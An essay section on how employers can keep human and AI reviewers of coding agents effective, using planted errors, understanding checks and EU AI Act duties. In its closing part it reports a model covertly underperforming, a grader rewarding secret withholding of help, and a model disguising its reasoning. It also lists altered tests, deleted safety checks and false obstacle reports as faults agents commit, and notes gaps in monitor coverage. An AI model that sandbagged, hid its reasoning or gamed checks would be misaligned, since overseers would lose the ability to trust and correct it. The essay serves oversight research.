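Real faults may be too rare to show whether a supervisor is still looking for them. Airports have the same problem, because an X-ray operator can work for years without seeing a bomb. They use a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the operator reports a threat, the software displays a message that the image was artificial, and the operator looks at the real bag again. If the operator passes the bag, the software reports the miss. This gives operators feedback on the job and provides the airport with a record of hits and misses.

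Real threats are also harder to catch because they are rare. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools among other objects in images that resembled X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later found the same tendency in newly trained American airport screeners. Laboratory volunteers did better on rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback, which is a reason to expect planted images to help.

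If half the cases in a test of supervisors are faulty, as in the insurance office's quarterly exercise, people will probably catch a larger share of the faults than they do at work, where faults are rarer. When targets are rare, people seem mainly to become less willing to report them, while their ability to tell targets from other objects changes less. The test should therefore distort the sensitivity index, d', less than the share of errors caught. Measuring what people catch on an ordinary day requires planting errors in their normal work.

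Airports have also used planted images to evaluate training. In 2007 Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues reported that computer-based training improved screeners' detection of these images on the job. That is better evidence than a classroom test, although the planted images may differ from real threats. Screeners can learn to recognise the pictures in a small library, or notice that an artificial item looks slightly out of place.

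The images also test only one part of a checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The attempts also tested body scanners and physical searches, so they don't measure the performance of X-ray operators. They show that an organisation that uses planted images can still fail when real objects and people arrive together.

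Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the work of AI agents and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. They don't report a trial, so the airport evidence is the best available guide. A coding team could plant a changed test, a deleted safety check or a false report of an obstacle. The team would need a private list of the planted errors and an automatic block that keeps them out of the live system, since a reviewer will sooner or later approve one.

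Suppose a reviewer checks 40 changes a week, two of which contain a planted error. After 13 weeks, the reviewer has seen 26 planted errors and caught 20, or 77%. The true rate could be from about 58% to 89%. This is enough data to identify a reviewer who has stopped reading, but not enough to rank reviewers. Calculating d', a measure of how well a reviewer distinguishes faulty changes from sound ones, also requires someone to determine which rejected changes were actually sound.

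Planted errors can damage trust. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will aim for whatever the employer measures. Reviewers who know that planted errors are always in the test files will look there first. The team should tell reviewers that the programme exists, keep changing the errors, and use the results to adjust workloads before using them to judge anyone.

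### Testing whether people understand the work

Someone who can catch planted errors may still be unable to explain what an agent has built. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has encountered this problem with research papers. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. For its 2027 meeting, STOC requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

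Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one author visible, and cover why the problem matters, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC also limits each author to five submissions, which protects the reviewers' time.

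STOC calls these policies experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos show which authors understand their work. An author could rehearse an explanation written by AI, and reviewers watching a recording cannot ask questions. A nervous expert may also give a poor talk.

An employer can test an engineer's understanding better with a short conversation. Before the engineer approves a large change, a colleague might ask what would break if one part were removed, or which customers the change affects. The answers are hard to rehearse because the engineer doesn't know the questions in advance. One such conversation a week would take perhaps 15 minutes.

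Another option is to ask the engineer to extend the code without the agent. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task, but the people who used them understood the code less well. They lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the code alone, which a test of only the first task would not have shown.

### What the EU AI Act requires

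The European Union's AI Act is the main law that sets duties for such supervisors. Three of its articles matter here.

| Article | Who must act | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | As first adopted, measures to give staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy", suited to their knowledge and the way they use the system |
| 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system |
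| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent in a software company is usually not high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 do not cover much of the supervision described above.

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed amendments in 2026 that delayed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, also proposed replacing the companies' duty in Article 4 with a duty on governments to encourage training. Employers should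 therefore check the amended wording rather than rely on older guidance.

Article 26 gives employers a strong reason to provide supervisors with authority and support as well as training. It does not specify how to measure competence or how often. A company could train a supervisor in 2027, never test that person again and still have a certificate to show an inspector in 2032. Arguably, a supervisor who has lost the skill no longer has the "necessary competence", so the employer's duty lasts as long as the person does the job. But the Act does not require supervisors to work a minimum number of shifts, as American reactor operators must, or to practise without the system.

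Gaube and colleagues point out that regulators will find it hard to test whether supervision meets the law, because the criteria are hard to measure. An employer can make up for this by keeping a list of faults, results from planted errors, times from stopping drills and a date for each supervisor's next unaided test. These records would not guarantee compliance, but they are much better evidence of competence than a course attendance list.

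### Whether supervision wears people out

Mitchell and colleagues think that in current practice "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they expect people who only supervise to lose skill, and they add that constant approvals wear down the judgement that supervision needs. Employers and developers should therefore provide extensive support, such as planted errors, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI.

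The argument about fatigue is the better supported part. It does not depend on a loss of skill, since even an expert cannot read 20,000 lines a week and think about each one. The claim that supervising destroys skill is too general. Mitchell and colleagues rely on older research on automation, self-reports, and early evidence from brain recordings of people writing essays. The colonoscopy studies gave mixed results, and the clearest loss was among the accountants, who had handed over whole tasks. A supervisor who regularly works through difficult cases and learns the outcome might even improve.

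They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the person is still trying to follow it. This reply is good for long-running agents with wide permissions but weaker for an agent that drafts a document and waits.

Mitchell and colleagues have not shown that their whole programme works, and every part of it takes time. But it has the advantage that breaks, rotation and planted errors do not depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. They also identify a risk that employers may overlook. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, careless approvals can train it to produce work that is easy to approve. A company that sends such data to a developer could leave out approvals from periods when reviewers were missing planted errors.

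### Whether AI checkers should take over

The first argument for AI checkers is scale. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated system screened each action before the agent carried it out, making more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000.

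At ten seconds per decision, checking every action would take more than 17,000 full-time staff, so people can't realistically replace AI for this work. But about 11 people could review all of the roughly 21,000 blocked actions, at five minutes each. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human supervision may be impossible when many agents work together, and that such systems may need restrictions built in beforehand.

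The billion actions that the checker allowed are harder to review. If one in 100,000 of them were harmful, there would be about 10,000 harmful actions, yet a random sample of 10,000 allowed actions would have a 90% chance of containing none. Sampling alone is therefore not enough to test the checker when faults are this rare. People can also plant 300 harmful actions of known kinds, isolated from live systems. If the checker misses 15, its miss rate for those kinds is probably between 3% and 8%, but its miss rate for kinds that nobody thought to plant remains unknown.

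Astra's covert underperformance was of that unknown kind until researchers noticed it. IT之家 also reports that, in certain tests, one of the automated graders used in Astra's training rated secretly withholding help above openly refusing or fully completing the task. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour. Still, it took people to discover that an AI checker had favoured the fault they would most want it to catch.

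Checkers may also lose some of their evidence. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra is more likely than earlier models to disguise its reasoning, though it cannot yet do so consistently on harder problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that understanding what models can do gets harder as they become more capable. Disguised reasoning would affect a checker who mainly reads an agent's reasoning more than one who examines the files the agent changed or the money it moved.

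Adding a person helps only if the person catches different errors. Suppose a team plants 200 errors. The AI checker and a human reviewer each judge all of them, without seeing the other's answer:

| | Person catches it | Person misses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker catches it | 154 | 26 |
| AI checker misses it | 6 | 14 |

The checker misses 10% of the 200 planted errors and the person misses 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 4 of the same errors. Here both miss 14, three and a half times as many as the team would expect from the separate scores. These figures are invented, but any team that plants errors can make the same kind of table.

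People and AI checkers could easily share blind spots. Both may rely on the agent's confident summary or accept the same incomplete tests. The person may also have written the checker's instructions and left out a danger they hadn't thought of. Two AI models can share blind spots too. One developer in Dhanorkar's study felt safer when two agents gave matching answers to the same prompt, but agreement is weak evidence if both learned from much the same material.

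The team can reduce the overlap by giving each checker different evidence. The AI might read the code and the full record of actions, while the person tries the finished product with a few real customers' cases. The person should also record a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict. If the person and the AI still both miss 14 of the planted errors in the next round, the team needs a different kind of check, because a second person with the same background would probably miss them too.

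OpenAI has combined the two approaches. It paused access to an agent designed for long tasks after the agent failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests, added automated monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

The evidence favours letting AI checkers screen most of the work, with people responsible for what the checkers cannot determine on their own. People have to decide what counts as a fault, plant test errors, investigate stalled projects and work out the right answer when two checkers disagree. This may take only a few people, but they need deep knowledge of the subject and regular work without the tool. If they would also have to replace the checkers during a failure, the reserve calculation shows how much skill they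 need on the first day of the failure.
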